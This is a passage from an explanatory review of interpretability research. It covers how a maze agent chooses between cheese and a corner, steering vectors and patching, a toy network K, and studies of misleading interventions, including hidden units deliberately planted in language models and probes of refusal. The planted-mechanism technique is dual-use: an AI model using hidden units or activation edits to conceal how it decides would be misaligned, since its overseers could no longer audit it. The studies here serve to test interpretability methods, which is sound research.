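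They then used logistic regression to predict from distances in the maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. This has the same form as a linear probe, but its inputs were distances instead of activations. Three distances gave stable results, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was larger. With all three, the predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes not used for fitting, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent reaches the cheese.

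| Distance | Accuracy using only this distance | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances eliminates a little over a third of the baseline's errors. No predictor could eliminate them all, because the agent draws each action at random from its probabilities. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not improve predictions on its own (71.2%), so there is little sign that the corner attracts the agent less when it is farther away.

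The evidence is weakest for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. This distance tends to rise with the number of steps to the cheese, which makes their effects hard to separate. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, with n from 3 to 15. The number of steps to the cheese and the distance from cheese to corner had negative coefficients in all 13, but the straight-line distance to the cheese had a coefficient of zero in three networks and a slightly positive one in another. In a second batch of 10,000 runs of the main network, leaving the straight-line distance to the cheese out of the regression did not reduce accuracy.

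Editing mazes gives more direct evidence about whether the number of steps to the cheese matters. When the researchers rearranged the walls to make the walk to the cheese longer but left the straight-line distances unchanged, the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. In another pair of mazes, the agent took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner but refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

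Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one it follows. The results rule out a single fixed cue, because an agent that always followed the cheese would have reached it in nearly every maze, and one that always followed the corner would have reached the cheese only by accident. If the agent chose at random, regardless of the maze, the distances would not have improved the predictions. The results also count against an agent that assigns fixed values to cheese and corner and discounts each by the number of steps, because the straight-line distance from cheese to corner would not affect its choice.

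A single rule would make the same choices as several goals if it added up the attractions of the cheese and the corner, and gave the cheese less weight the farther it was from the corner. Network B in the toy example also follows one rule that never changes, but a strong enough shape cue could outweigh the texture. To tell a single rule from separate goals, researchers would have to find out how the network computes its choice.

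### Eleven channels that track the cheese

To find where the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and watched the activations. In channel 55, activations were about 0.6 at the cheese's position and about −0.2 elsewhere, and the positive spot moved with the cheese. They identified 11 such channels by eye, out of 128. The cheese's position can therefore be read from the activations without training a probe.

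Ablation gave a first sign that the network uses these channels. Setting channel 55 to zero reduced the agent's pursuit of the cheese slightly but consistently in dozens of mazes, with no other visible effect on its behavior. The reduction may be small because ten other channels carry the same information.

Patching all 11 channels at once is a better test. Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze and replaced the activations of these channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even though the walls differ. If the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved there.

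Across 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is good evidence that the network relies on information about the cheese's position carried by these channels. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something else, or that combining channels from two mazes disturbs the network.

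The figure may have been only 40% because both cheese positions called for the same move at the decision square, because the agent was heading for the corner anyway, or because the other 117 channels still indicated where the cheese really was, as the second copy of the shape did in network D. Counting changed actions is a looser test than interchange intervention accuracy, which would require the new action to be the one that leads to the relocated cheese.

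A second measurement gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers patched the channels for every position of the agent and averaged the change in action probabilities. They did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels.

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

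As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a different place. But even with the cheese in the same place, when patching them should have had almost no effect, it had more effect than patching random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels that affect the output more in general.

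The averages are small partly because most squares in a maze are in corridors, where the agent has no real choice. If a patch completely reversed the agent's decision at one square out of 100 and changed nothing else, the average change would be only 1%. It is therefore more useful to measure the share of actions that change at decision squares.

In individual mazes, when the activations patched into the channels came from a maze with the cheese near the top-right corner, the agent usually went to where that cheese had been. When they came from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually ignored that location and went to the top-right corner, just as it tends to ignore real cheese far from that corner.

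According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the Heist agent uses the same channels for all its targets and distinguishes the targets by how strongly those channels activate.

### Redirecting the agent with one activation

If the rest of the network gets the cheese's location from channel 55, changing the location encoded there should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in channel 55, to +5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Setting every other activation in the channel to −0.2 had much the same effect, so the rest of the channel's pattern seems to matter little.

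To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and aimed the edit at every open square in turn. For a target t steps from the start, they calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t),

where p_i is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at step i of the direct path. Taking the t-th root keeps long paths from scoring badly just because they are long. For a path of four steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, P is 0.78, while the probability of walking the whole path without a wrong move is 0.36.

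In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all squares. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. These figures are not success rates. If P were 0.647 on a ten-step path, the agent would walk it without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6% of the time. The agent can recover from a wrong move, so it reaches the target more often than that.

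An activation of +5.5 is about nine times the value that real cheese produces in channel 55, so this edit is only weak evidence that the channel ordinarily controls the agent. The edit to all 11 channels is more convincing because it uses +1.0, which is much closer to channel 55's natural value. It also works slightly better. Perhaps a single channel needs an extreme value to make up for the other ten, which don't indicate cheese at the target.

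Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese, outside the 11 channels. That is likely, but part of the gap may arise because real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations, which a single number per channel imitates only crudely. Patching the 11 channels with their activations from a maze with cheese on the target square would better distinguish the two explanations.

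The edits sometimes failed, and the pattern of failures showed that the agent treats an artificial cheese signal much as it treats the cheese itself. Targets far from the path between the start and the top-right corner were harder to reach, although on average the edit made the agent more likely to head for its target at every distance from that path. One of the researchers informally estimated that in the largest mazes the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right corner.

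### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The network's first steering vector came from a single pair of images of the same maze, with the agent at the start in both:

v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(maze without cheese).

Mini and colleagues subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of the agent's walk. At the starting square, the result is trivial because the subtraction gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. Everywhere else, the agent's position in the image has changed, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to do the same.

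At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of moving toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, and the agent mostly headed for the corner instead. A random vector with entries of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the cheese vector doesn't work merely by disturbing the network. But adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. If it represented how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have made the agent pursue cheese more.

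The researchers propose that the vector instead represents the sight of cheese at a particular place. On this account, subtracting it hides the cheese, and adding it gives the network information it already has. As this explanation predicts, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place, within about two squares, though the walls could be different. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the agent's behavior as removing the cheese from the image. In at least one other maze the effects differed, so hiding the cheese is a good approximation but not the full explanation.

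Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector for the corner. Opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze makes the agent more inclined to go there. The top-right vector is therefore

v_corner = h(maze with the path opened) − h(original maze),

with the cheese and the agent in the same places in both. Adding it drew the agent toward the top right. In the maze where the agent normally settled in a dead end below the corner, it now went all the way. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector.

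Turner could not explain this. One possibility is that the top-right vector also represents something visible at a particular place, in this case an open path. The original maze has no such path, so adding the vector supplies one, while subtracting it removes something that isn't there. The cheese is already in the maze, so the cheese vector works when subtracted instead. One of Turner's transfers between mazes fits this idea. Small mazes appear in the middle of the network's input image, surrounded by padding, and a top-right vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one.

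The top-right vector is fairly robust to changes in strength. In one maze, it had a minor effect at half strength and a large effect at full strength. At five times full strength it still sent the agent to the corner, but at 20 times it made the agent more likely to move down or left. In small mazes, the vector often had no effect.

Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, so the network can evidently respond to changes in one cue without losing its response to the other. Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks in the series. It worked on every network that ever goes out of its way for cheese, though the result for n = 2 was ambiguous. The n = 1 network ignores the cheese, so it had no cheese-seeking to remove.

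### Late channels that signal a direction

Halfway through the network, some channels indicate where the cheese is. By the end, the network must have turned this information into a move. In July 2023, another researcher examined the last convolutional layer, just before the fully connected layers, using two mazes that differed in a single wall. The way to the cheese led up in one maze and right in the other. The researcher also rotated both mazes, which gave eight images. The activations of channel 121 added up to more than 35 in the two images where the way to the cheese led up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six.

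In mazes with the cheese in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up from the agent's position. With the cheese elsewhere, it no longer did, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time. Channel 73 did the same for moves to the right. The experimenter placed the agent on decision squares and selected cases where this channel's total was above 30:

| Position of the cheese | Agent went right | Right was the way to the cheese |
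|---|---|---|
| Training region | 98% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 33% |

With the cheese elsewhere, most moves to the right led to the corner. The later layers apparently respond to these channels the same way in both situations, but the channels no longer reliably indicate where the cheese is. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

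To test whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, the experimenter set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 52% of the mazes with the edit and 40% without it. The edit turned failure into success in 15.7% of mazes and success into failure in 3.5%. Zero is a reasonable replacement value because the channel is often close to zero in ordinary runs.

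The result shows that channel 121 pushes the agent upward, which often keeps it from reaching the cheese in these mazes. It doesn't show that the channel represents the corner as a goal. The agent starts at the bottom left, so going up is rarely the correct move when the cheese is at the bottom right. Any edit that made the agent less likely to go up would probably have helped. The same edit could make the agent do worse when the cheese is above it. Comparing channel 121 with randomly chosen channels would also have strengthened the result.

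Channel 121 is best understood as a signal for a move that either cue can trigger. By this layer, the network has at least partly combined the two cues, so removing the signal can't remove only the pull of the corner. The signal is also spread over more than a few channels. When the experimenter zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important for one maze, the agent's action probabilities changed a lot, but it would still have gone to the cheese.

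### Does channel 55 encode a belief or a motive?

Mini and colleagues at first described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. In the discussion of their original blog post, a reader objected that the channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief whether or not the agent wants the cheese. If channel 55 encodes that belief, editing it changes where the agent goes without changing its goal.

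Two members of the Mini and colleagues team replied. Peli Grietzer argued that the channels do more than encode a position, because different channels seem to start computations that encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, editing channel 42 affected the agent only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channels 55 and 88 had broader effects. Turner explained that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the computation attracts the agent to a target that normally coincides with the cheese, which includes a signal for the cheese's position. He added that any motivation in a network must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation when examined one at a time.

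The reader accepted that motives must consist of simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans may respond to a false belief in many ways, so the experimenter couldn't count on any particular behavior. Changing what the agent values, if some part of it encodes values, might work better. Turner agreed that redirecting a highly capable agent in this way was probably impractical and said he was mainly interested in how training produces motives.

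The experiments favor the reader's interpretation of what the edits do. Subtracting the cheese vector usually works like hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the agent pursue cheese more. When an edit to the channels makes cheese appear to be in an unfavorable place, the agent often ignores it, as it does real cheese there. In all these cases the apparent position of the cheese changes, while the agent's readiness to pursue cheese in a given place seems to stay the same. An edit to a motive should do the opposite, for example by making the agent take long detours for distant cheese that it normally ignores, but none of the edits has clearly done that.

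Grietzer's reply could still be right about what happens after channel 55. If separate channels feed separate computations, each with its own conditions for pursuing cheese, then the difference between belief and motive is partly a difference between earlier and later steps. The evidence for this is a handful of edits to individual channels, and Mini and colleagues said they didn't yet understand how later layers use any of these channels.

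Under either interpretation, the network relies on the cheese, because changing the signal changes the output. The interpretations differ in what they predict an edit will do. A false belief about one place should affect only how the agent acts toward that place, while a changed motive should affect how it acts wherever the cheese is.

### Behavior and internals side by side

| Question | Behavior | Internals |
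|---|---|---|
| Does the agent rely on the cheese? | Yes: it reached the cheese in 71.4% of conflict mazes | Yes, partly through 11 channels that track its position |
| Does it rely on the corner? | Yes: it often went toward the corner instead, and more so with an open path to it | Adding a vector strengthens the pull, but no known channels represent the corner as a goal |
| What decides between them? | Mainly the distance from cheese to corner and the walk to the cheese | Unknown; late channels signal the chosen direction |

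The two kinds of evidence agree best on the influence of the cheese's position. In the regression, the agent was less likely to pursue cheese far from the corner, and in the patching and single-activation experiments, it was less likely to follow an artificial signal there. This makes it more likely that the edits act through the mechanism the network ordinarily uses to find cheese, even where their strength is unnatural.

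Each approach also revealed something that the other would have missed. Runs alone could not have shown that 11 channels carry the same position, or that an agent can lose sight of the cheese and still navigate well. The conflict mazes show that the agent often doesn't go to the cheese. Someone who saw only the channels might expect it to go there every time, because the network registers cheese in every part of the maze.

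Neither approach has shown how the network chooses between cheese and corner. The choice probably happens between the channels halfway through the network, which register the cheese, and the last convolutional layer, which signals a move. It is also unclear why the agent sometimes goes to neither place. The regression only predicts whether the agent reaches the cheese, and the top-right vector can correct the behavior in at least one maze but doesn't show what caused it.

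## Why behavioral and internal attributions disagree

Behavioral and internal methods can identify different features as the one a network relies on, even when every experiment is sound. A network small enough to calculate by hand shows how.

Network K decides whether a picture shows a cat (+1) or an elephant (−1). The picture has three cues: the shape s, the texture t, and the background c, which is +1 if light and −1 if dark. In training, shape and texture always agree, and the background has nothing to do with the animal. The network has four units, h₁ = s, h₂ = t, h₃ = t and h₄ = c, and its answer is the sign of

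z = h₁ + 2·clip(h₂ + h₃) + 4·max(0, h₄ − 2),

where clip limits a number to the range from −1 to 1. On training pictures, z is 3 for cats and −3 for elephants, so every answer is right. The last term is always zero because h₄ never exceeds 1.

Suppose a network computes z = s + 2t, where s is the shape cue and t is the texture cue, each +1 for cat and −1 for elephant, and the sign of z gives the answer. For a cat with elephant skin, z = 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers "elephant". On a silhouette, t = 0 and z = s, so shape determines the answer. If the shape is missing, z = 2t, so texture does. Suppressing either cue therefore does not reduce accuracy.

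A probe can read all three cues perfectly inside the network. Setting h₂ to zero never changes z, because h₃ alone is enough to reach the limit of the clip function. But if an experimenter patches h₂ from a picture with cat fur into the run on the cat with elephant skin, the two copies of the texture cancel out, z becomes 1, and the answer changes to "cat". Adding 4 to h₄ raises it to 3 or 5, so the last term becomes 4 or 12 and every "elephant" answer changes to "cat".

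Concept erasure gives yet another result. An eraser fitted to the training pictures removes the direction that shape and texture share, (1, 1, 1, 0), by subtracting the average of h₁, h₂ and h₃ from each of them. On training pictures this makes z zero, so the network gives no answer.

| Method | Result | Conclusion from this result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict test | Answer follows texture | The network uses texture, not shape |
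| Suppressing texture | No loss of accuracy | Texture doesn't matter |
| Suppressing shape | No loss of accuracy | Shape doesn't matter |
| Probing | All three cues decodable | The network uses all three |
| Zeroing h₂ | No change | h₂ doesn't matter |
| Patching h₂ in the conflict picture | "Elephant" becomes "cat" | h₂ determines the answer |
| Erasing texture | No answer on training pictures | The network uses only texture |
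| Adding 4 to h₄ | Every "elephant" becomes "cat" | The network uses the background |

All of these results are correct, but most of the conclusions drawn from them are wrong. The formula shows that the output depends on texture when texture is present and on shape when it is missing, and that the background never affects the output.

### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the methods measure different things. The conflict test measures which cue has priority, suppression measures whether a cue is necessary, and the silhouette shows whether shape is sufficient. In Network K, texture has priority, each of the two cues is sufficient, and neither is necessary. To find all of this, an experimenter has to test shape and texture in every combination of present, absent and reversed, and record z as well as the answer. Reversing the shape of an ordinary cat lowers z from 3 to 1 without changing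 the answer, so shape would seem to have no influence while texture is present if the experimenter recorded only the answers.

Redundancy explains why zeroing h₂ has no effect. Removing the suspected copies together tests for this, and also helps with the self-repair seen in language models. But the backup may be a different cue instead of another copy. With h₂ and h₃ both at zero, Network K still classifies every training picture correctly because it relies on shape. The test should therefore include conflict pictures, on which the backup cue gives a different answer. Network K's answer for the cat with elephant skin then changes from "elephant" to "cat".

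An experimenter may also edit the wrong place. A probe trained on ordinary pictures would predict texture from h₁ with perfect accuracy, because shape and texture agree in those pictures. But patching h₁ from an ordinary cat into the cat with elephant skin changes nothing, because h₁ is +1 in both. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network ignores texture. Patching the whole layer would reveal the mistake, because it must reproduce the full effect of the other picture. The experimenter can then narrow down which units are responsible. In deeper networks, the search also has to cover layers and positions, because information about a cue can spread away from where it entered, as Wang and Lu found for image backgrounds.

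### Effects that depend on unnatural activations

Adding 4 to h₄ works only because it produces values that no picture produces. Such cases are harder to recognize in a real network, because many interventions produce somewhat unnatural activations and often do no harm. Grant and colleagues mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested possible checks on cases with a known answer. They added hidden units to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each unit computes max(0, u·x − b), where x is the input to a later layer and u is a direction. This is the same form as the last term in Network K. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any of their test prompts, so on those prompts the units output zero and the models behave as before.

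They then ran about 1.4 million interventions meant to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". If an intervention succeeded but the answer switched back when they turned the hidden units off, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

An obvious check is to measure how far the edited activations are from the nearest natural ones. Liu and Chen tested how often this distance was larger for an intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism than for a genuine success. Guessing would give 50%. On the pronoun task, the distance was larger in between 21% and 46% of comparisons, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

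A better check looks at the layers after the edit. It limits each later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. If LD is the difference between the logits of the two answers and LD′ is that difference with the limits in place, then

hidden-pathway contribution = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD′)) / median |LD|,

where the median is over natural runs. The same idea works in Network K, where the last term is zero for every picture and holding it at zero undoes the effect of adding 4 to h₄.

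This check ranked the two kinds of success correctly 82% to 100% of the time when individual units left their natural ranges. For one type of hidden unit, that result is almost guaranteed because the check switches off the units that define a wrong-mechanism success, and Liu and Chen treat it as a test of whether the method works at all. The check is more informative when every unit stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural, and there its accuracy fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A refined version reached 73% to 85% in some of these cases but only 48% on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

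Patching h₂ in Network K also creates a combination that no picture produces, h₂ = +1 with h₃ = −1, although each value is ordinary on its own. The patch was meant to change the texture, but the new answer, "cat", comes from the shape.

The risk seems greatest for directions that researchers optimize to change the output. On the pronoun task, when the hidden units were present during this optimization and could leave their natural ranges, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their effect from those units. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without added units, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of learned direction on the verb task. These figures may be too low because the check often misses unnatural combinations.

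### Edits that remove more than the cue

The erasure result in Network K is misleading because the edited direction carries shape as well as texture. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* a similar disagreement in a real network, a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They tested eight word patterns, such as whether a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". They had a language model rewrite reviews to remove each pattern while keeping the sentiment. The rewrites changed BERT's predicted probability by only 0.67 percentage points on average, and none of the eight effects was statistically significant. But when they used LEACE to erase the directions for the same patterns from the activations, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%.

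They attribute the fall to the loss of BERT's general representation of sentiment. This is likely, since reviews that contain "excellent" are mostly positive, and a direction that predicts the word will also predict the sentiment. In the input experiment, the reviews average 231 tokens and the rewriting had to preserve their sentiment, so the remaining words could make up for the missing ones. The experiment shows that BERT doesn't need these particular words, but it may still use them. It also covers only one trained network.

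One can check for this by fitting the eraser to data with enough conflict pictures to make the cues independent, then testing whether the other information survives. In Network K, the eraser then removes only (0, 1, 1, 0), shape survives, and the answer for a cat with elephant skin changes to "cat". The eraser fitted to the training pictures removes too much from ordinary pictures but too little from conflict pictures such as this one. It leaves the activations other than h₄ at (4/3, −2/3, −2/3), so z is −2/3 and the network still answers by texture.

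### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even with these checks, a correct result can fail to support the claim based on it. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three levels of Judea Pearl's "causal ladder" and use a language model's refusals as their example.

| Level | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable there | The layer computes refusal |
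| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new kinds of prompts |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. The probe's perfect accuracy in detecting the background in Network K is evidence of an association, so it can't show that the background affects the answer. Changes to the input and changes to the activations are both interventions, so they are at the same level. The result of adding 4 to h₄ supports the claim that a large enough value of h₄ changes the answer. It doesn't support the claim that changing the background changes the answer,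 which is about a different intervention and is false.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models grade 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could imply a stronger claim than the method supported, for example when a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" a property. That figure depends on reading "encodes" as a causal claim, which many researchers may not intend. A more lenient reading of such conventional phrases lowers it to 47%. The study did not assess whether the findings were right.

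The line between intervention and counterfactual is less clear in networks than in medical trials. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed. If the network is deterministic, the second run shows what would have happened with that change. Joshi and colleagues still classify patching as an intervention, because a counterfactual claim also needs a justified model of what stays fixed, and they leave open when the two coincide. The distinction matters most for claims about cues. A second run can show that the answer would have been "cat" with h₂ at +1, but to know whether it would have been "cat" without the texture, we also need to know which activations carry the texture.

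Evidence at the right level may also fit several explanations. Whenever shape and texture are both present at full strength, Network K answers t, just as a network that has never used shape would. Conflict pictures therefore can't distinguish the two networks, however many are used, but a single silhouette would. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, only one of them magnetized, whose difference can be detected with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

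### What settles whether a network relies on a cue

One view is that behavior under input changes is enough to show which feature a network relies on. People use a network by giving it inputs. Changing an input requires no guess about where the cue is, and it avoids the off-distribution activations that internal edits can create. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, no user would notice a difference. On this view the result for h₄ is irrelevant, because no picture raises h₄ above 1.

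This view's weakness is that experimenters can test only a small share of the possible inputs and often can't change one cue alone. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that removing a pattern from a text also changes some of its other properties.

On the opposing view, the mechanism answers the question because it determines what the network does on untested inputs. Network K's formula predicts every result in the first table, but no single result is enough to reconstruct the formula. Suppose a faulty camera overexposed the background so much that h₄ reached 3. The formula predicts that the network would then call every elephant a cat, which tests on ordinary pictures would not reveal.

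Researchers rarely know the full mechanism of a real network. Joshi and colleagues point out that a set of components sufficient for a behavior may be one of several such sets. In the maze network, researchers found channels that track the cheese but did not find how the network chooses between the cheese and the corner. Researchers can't determine what a network relies on from an incomplete account of its mechanism, but they can use that account to decide what to test.

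A third view, close to that of Joshi and colleagues, is that reliance is defined only relative to a class of interventions. For example, reversing the shape never changes Network K's answer when texture is at full strength, but always changes it when texture is absent. Both results describe the network accurately, and no further experiment could show that only one of them determines whether it relies on shape, so the question can't be answered until someone specifies which interventions count.

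The purpose of the question limits which interventions are relevant. Without that limit, a researcher could get any answer by choosing the right interventions, including that Network K relies on the background. To predict what the network will do with photographs, the relevant interventions are those that reproduce changes a photograph could cause. To control the network from inside, larger edits are relevant too. With this restriction, the relative view seems the most defensible of the three. It explains why input changes are usually the right standard for predicting behavior, and it still allows researchers to use the mechanism to decide which unusual inputs to test.

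Neel Nanda and colleagues take a more pragmatic approach, which Joshi and colleagues discuss. They would judge an internal finding by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks, not by whether it describes the network's true concepts. This avoids a common failure in which a method scores well on internal measures but reveals little about the network. A direction that lets researchers predict failures they would otherwise have missed is useful whatever its exact role.

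Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real task. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the data changed. The reply is correct, but it is mainly an argument for choosing harder tasks. A pragmatist who judged internal findings by how well they predict the results of new cue-conflict tests would also rule out rival explanations.

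### Combining the methods

An investigation that combines behavioral and internal tests should begin with a claim that names the cue, the inputs, the measure of the output and the kind of reliance. For example, "When shape and texture conflict at full strength, reversing the texture reverses network K's answer, and the effect runs through h₂ and h₃" could be shown false in several specific ways, whereas "Network K uses texture" is too vague to test.

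The experimenter then builds pairs of inputs that differ in one cue and uses them for both the input change and the patches. The table shows how z changes from its value of −1 for the cat with elephant skin.

| Cue reversed | Change in the input | Patch h₁ | Patch h₂ | Patch h₂ and h₃ | Patch h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | +4 | 0 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Shape | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

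Using matched pairs removes most of the disagreement. Patching h₂ and h₃ together reproduces the whole effect of texture, and patching h₁ reproduces the whole effect of shape. Reversing the background has no effect, so patching h₄ has no effect to reproduce, even if the network responds strongly when h₄ is set to an artificial value.

The last step is to use the internal account to predict the network's output on conflicts that weren't used to find that account. Suppose the texture can be faint, so that t lies between −1 and 1. The simpler formula s + 2t gives the same z as Network K's real formula whenever the texture is at full strength or absent, so none of the input tests so far could rule it out. But zeroing h₂ showed that one copy of the texture is enough to reach the limit, which suggests that a faint texture should have more influence than it would under s + 2t.

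For a cat's shape with texture −0.3, the simpler account gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, or "cat". The real formula gives 1 + 2·clip(−0.6) = −0.2, or "elephant". Texture outweighs shape once its strength passes 0.25, not 0.5 as the simpler account predicts. Here an internal experiment suggests which input to test, and the network's output on that input decides between the accounts.

*UNMASK* carries out the input side of such a procedure for two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model proposes surface patterns, written as short programs that can check any text, and a statistical filter keeps those that predict a label. For each of the ten remaining patterns, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at natural cue conflicts, which are training examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label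 from the one it predicts. In both models, all ten patterns were associated with more errors toward the label they predict.

Rewriting examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label then confirmed nine patterns in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Natural conflicts had therefore overstated the models' reliance on patterns, or at least how much of it could be confirmed, probably because sentences with a pattern also differ in other ways from sentences without it.

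One of the failures is inconclusive. Removing a combination such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other lowered BERT's probability for the predicted label by 7.4 percentage points on average. Negation words passed with a similar average drop of 7.9 points. But the test of combinations had only 27 pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and the researchers estimated that it had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

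The confirmed patterns also predicted behavior on new conflicts. Three of them involve sentences that share many words, which BERT takes as a sign that one follows from the other. HANS, a separate test set, includes pairs that share their words but in which neither sentence follows from the other. BERT got only 9.5% of these right. After training designed to reduce reliance on the confirmed patterns, it got 55.5% right, though the result varied widely between training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava did not run a matched internal intervention. They used erasure only to correct the model, so their results don't show where in BERT the patterns have their effect. They also removed co-occurring patterns together, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of the individual pattern.

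In one experiment in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained image classifiers on small photographs with a digit blended into the corner. The digit matched the class in nearly all the training images, and training on them raised the error of a ResNet-18 on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3%. To find which layers were responsible, they used an internal intervention, dividing each network into six blocks and training versions in which some blocks learned from clean images and others from images with the misleading digit.

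When a ResNet-18 shared one block with a network trained entirely on clean images and its other five blocks learned from misleading images around that block, up to 66% of the error added by training on misleading images disappeared. When the shared block came from a network trained entirely on misleading images and the other five learned from clean ones, at most 5.1% of the added error appeared. Adding up the six blocks gives 144% by the first measure and 11% by the second. Several blocks are therefore partly necessary for the shortcut, but none is close to sufficient, so either measure used alone would give a very different impression of where the shortcut is than the other would.

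Experiments that changed groups of blocks together found that earlier blocks mostly contribute by encoding the misleading cue and later ones by losing the useful features. Much of that loss is easy to reverse. Keeping the first five blocks of a ResNet-18 trained entirely on misleading images, and training a separate last layer on top of them with clean images, removed about 76% of the added error, so those blocks must still have carried useful information about the object.

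Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether their measures could explain which corrections work. Together with a few facts about which blocks had been changed, the measures accounted for 36% of the variation in success when they raised the learning rate of selected blocks, 54% when they lowered it, and 32% when they froze all blocks but one. For changes in weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the figures were 7% and 5%. These figures are weaker evidence than successful advance predictions would be, because the relationship was fitted to the same results it explains. The experiments also show which blocks contribute to a shortcut during training, and these may differ from the activations the finished network uses on a particular image.

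The same images would suit a fully matched experiment, in which an experimenter changes only the digit, patches the activations from the corner at each block, and measures how much of the resulting change in output each patch reproduces. The results should then predict how faint the digit has to be before the classifier goes back to classifying by the object.
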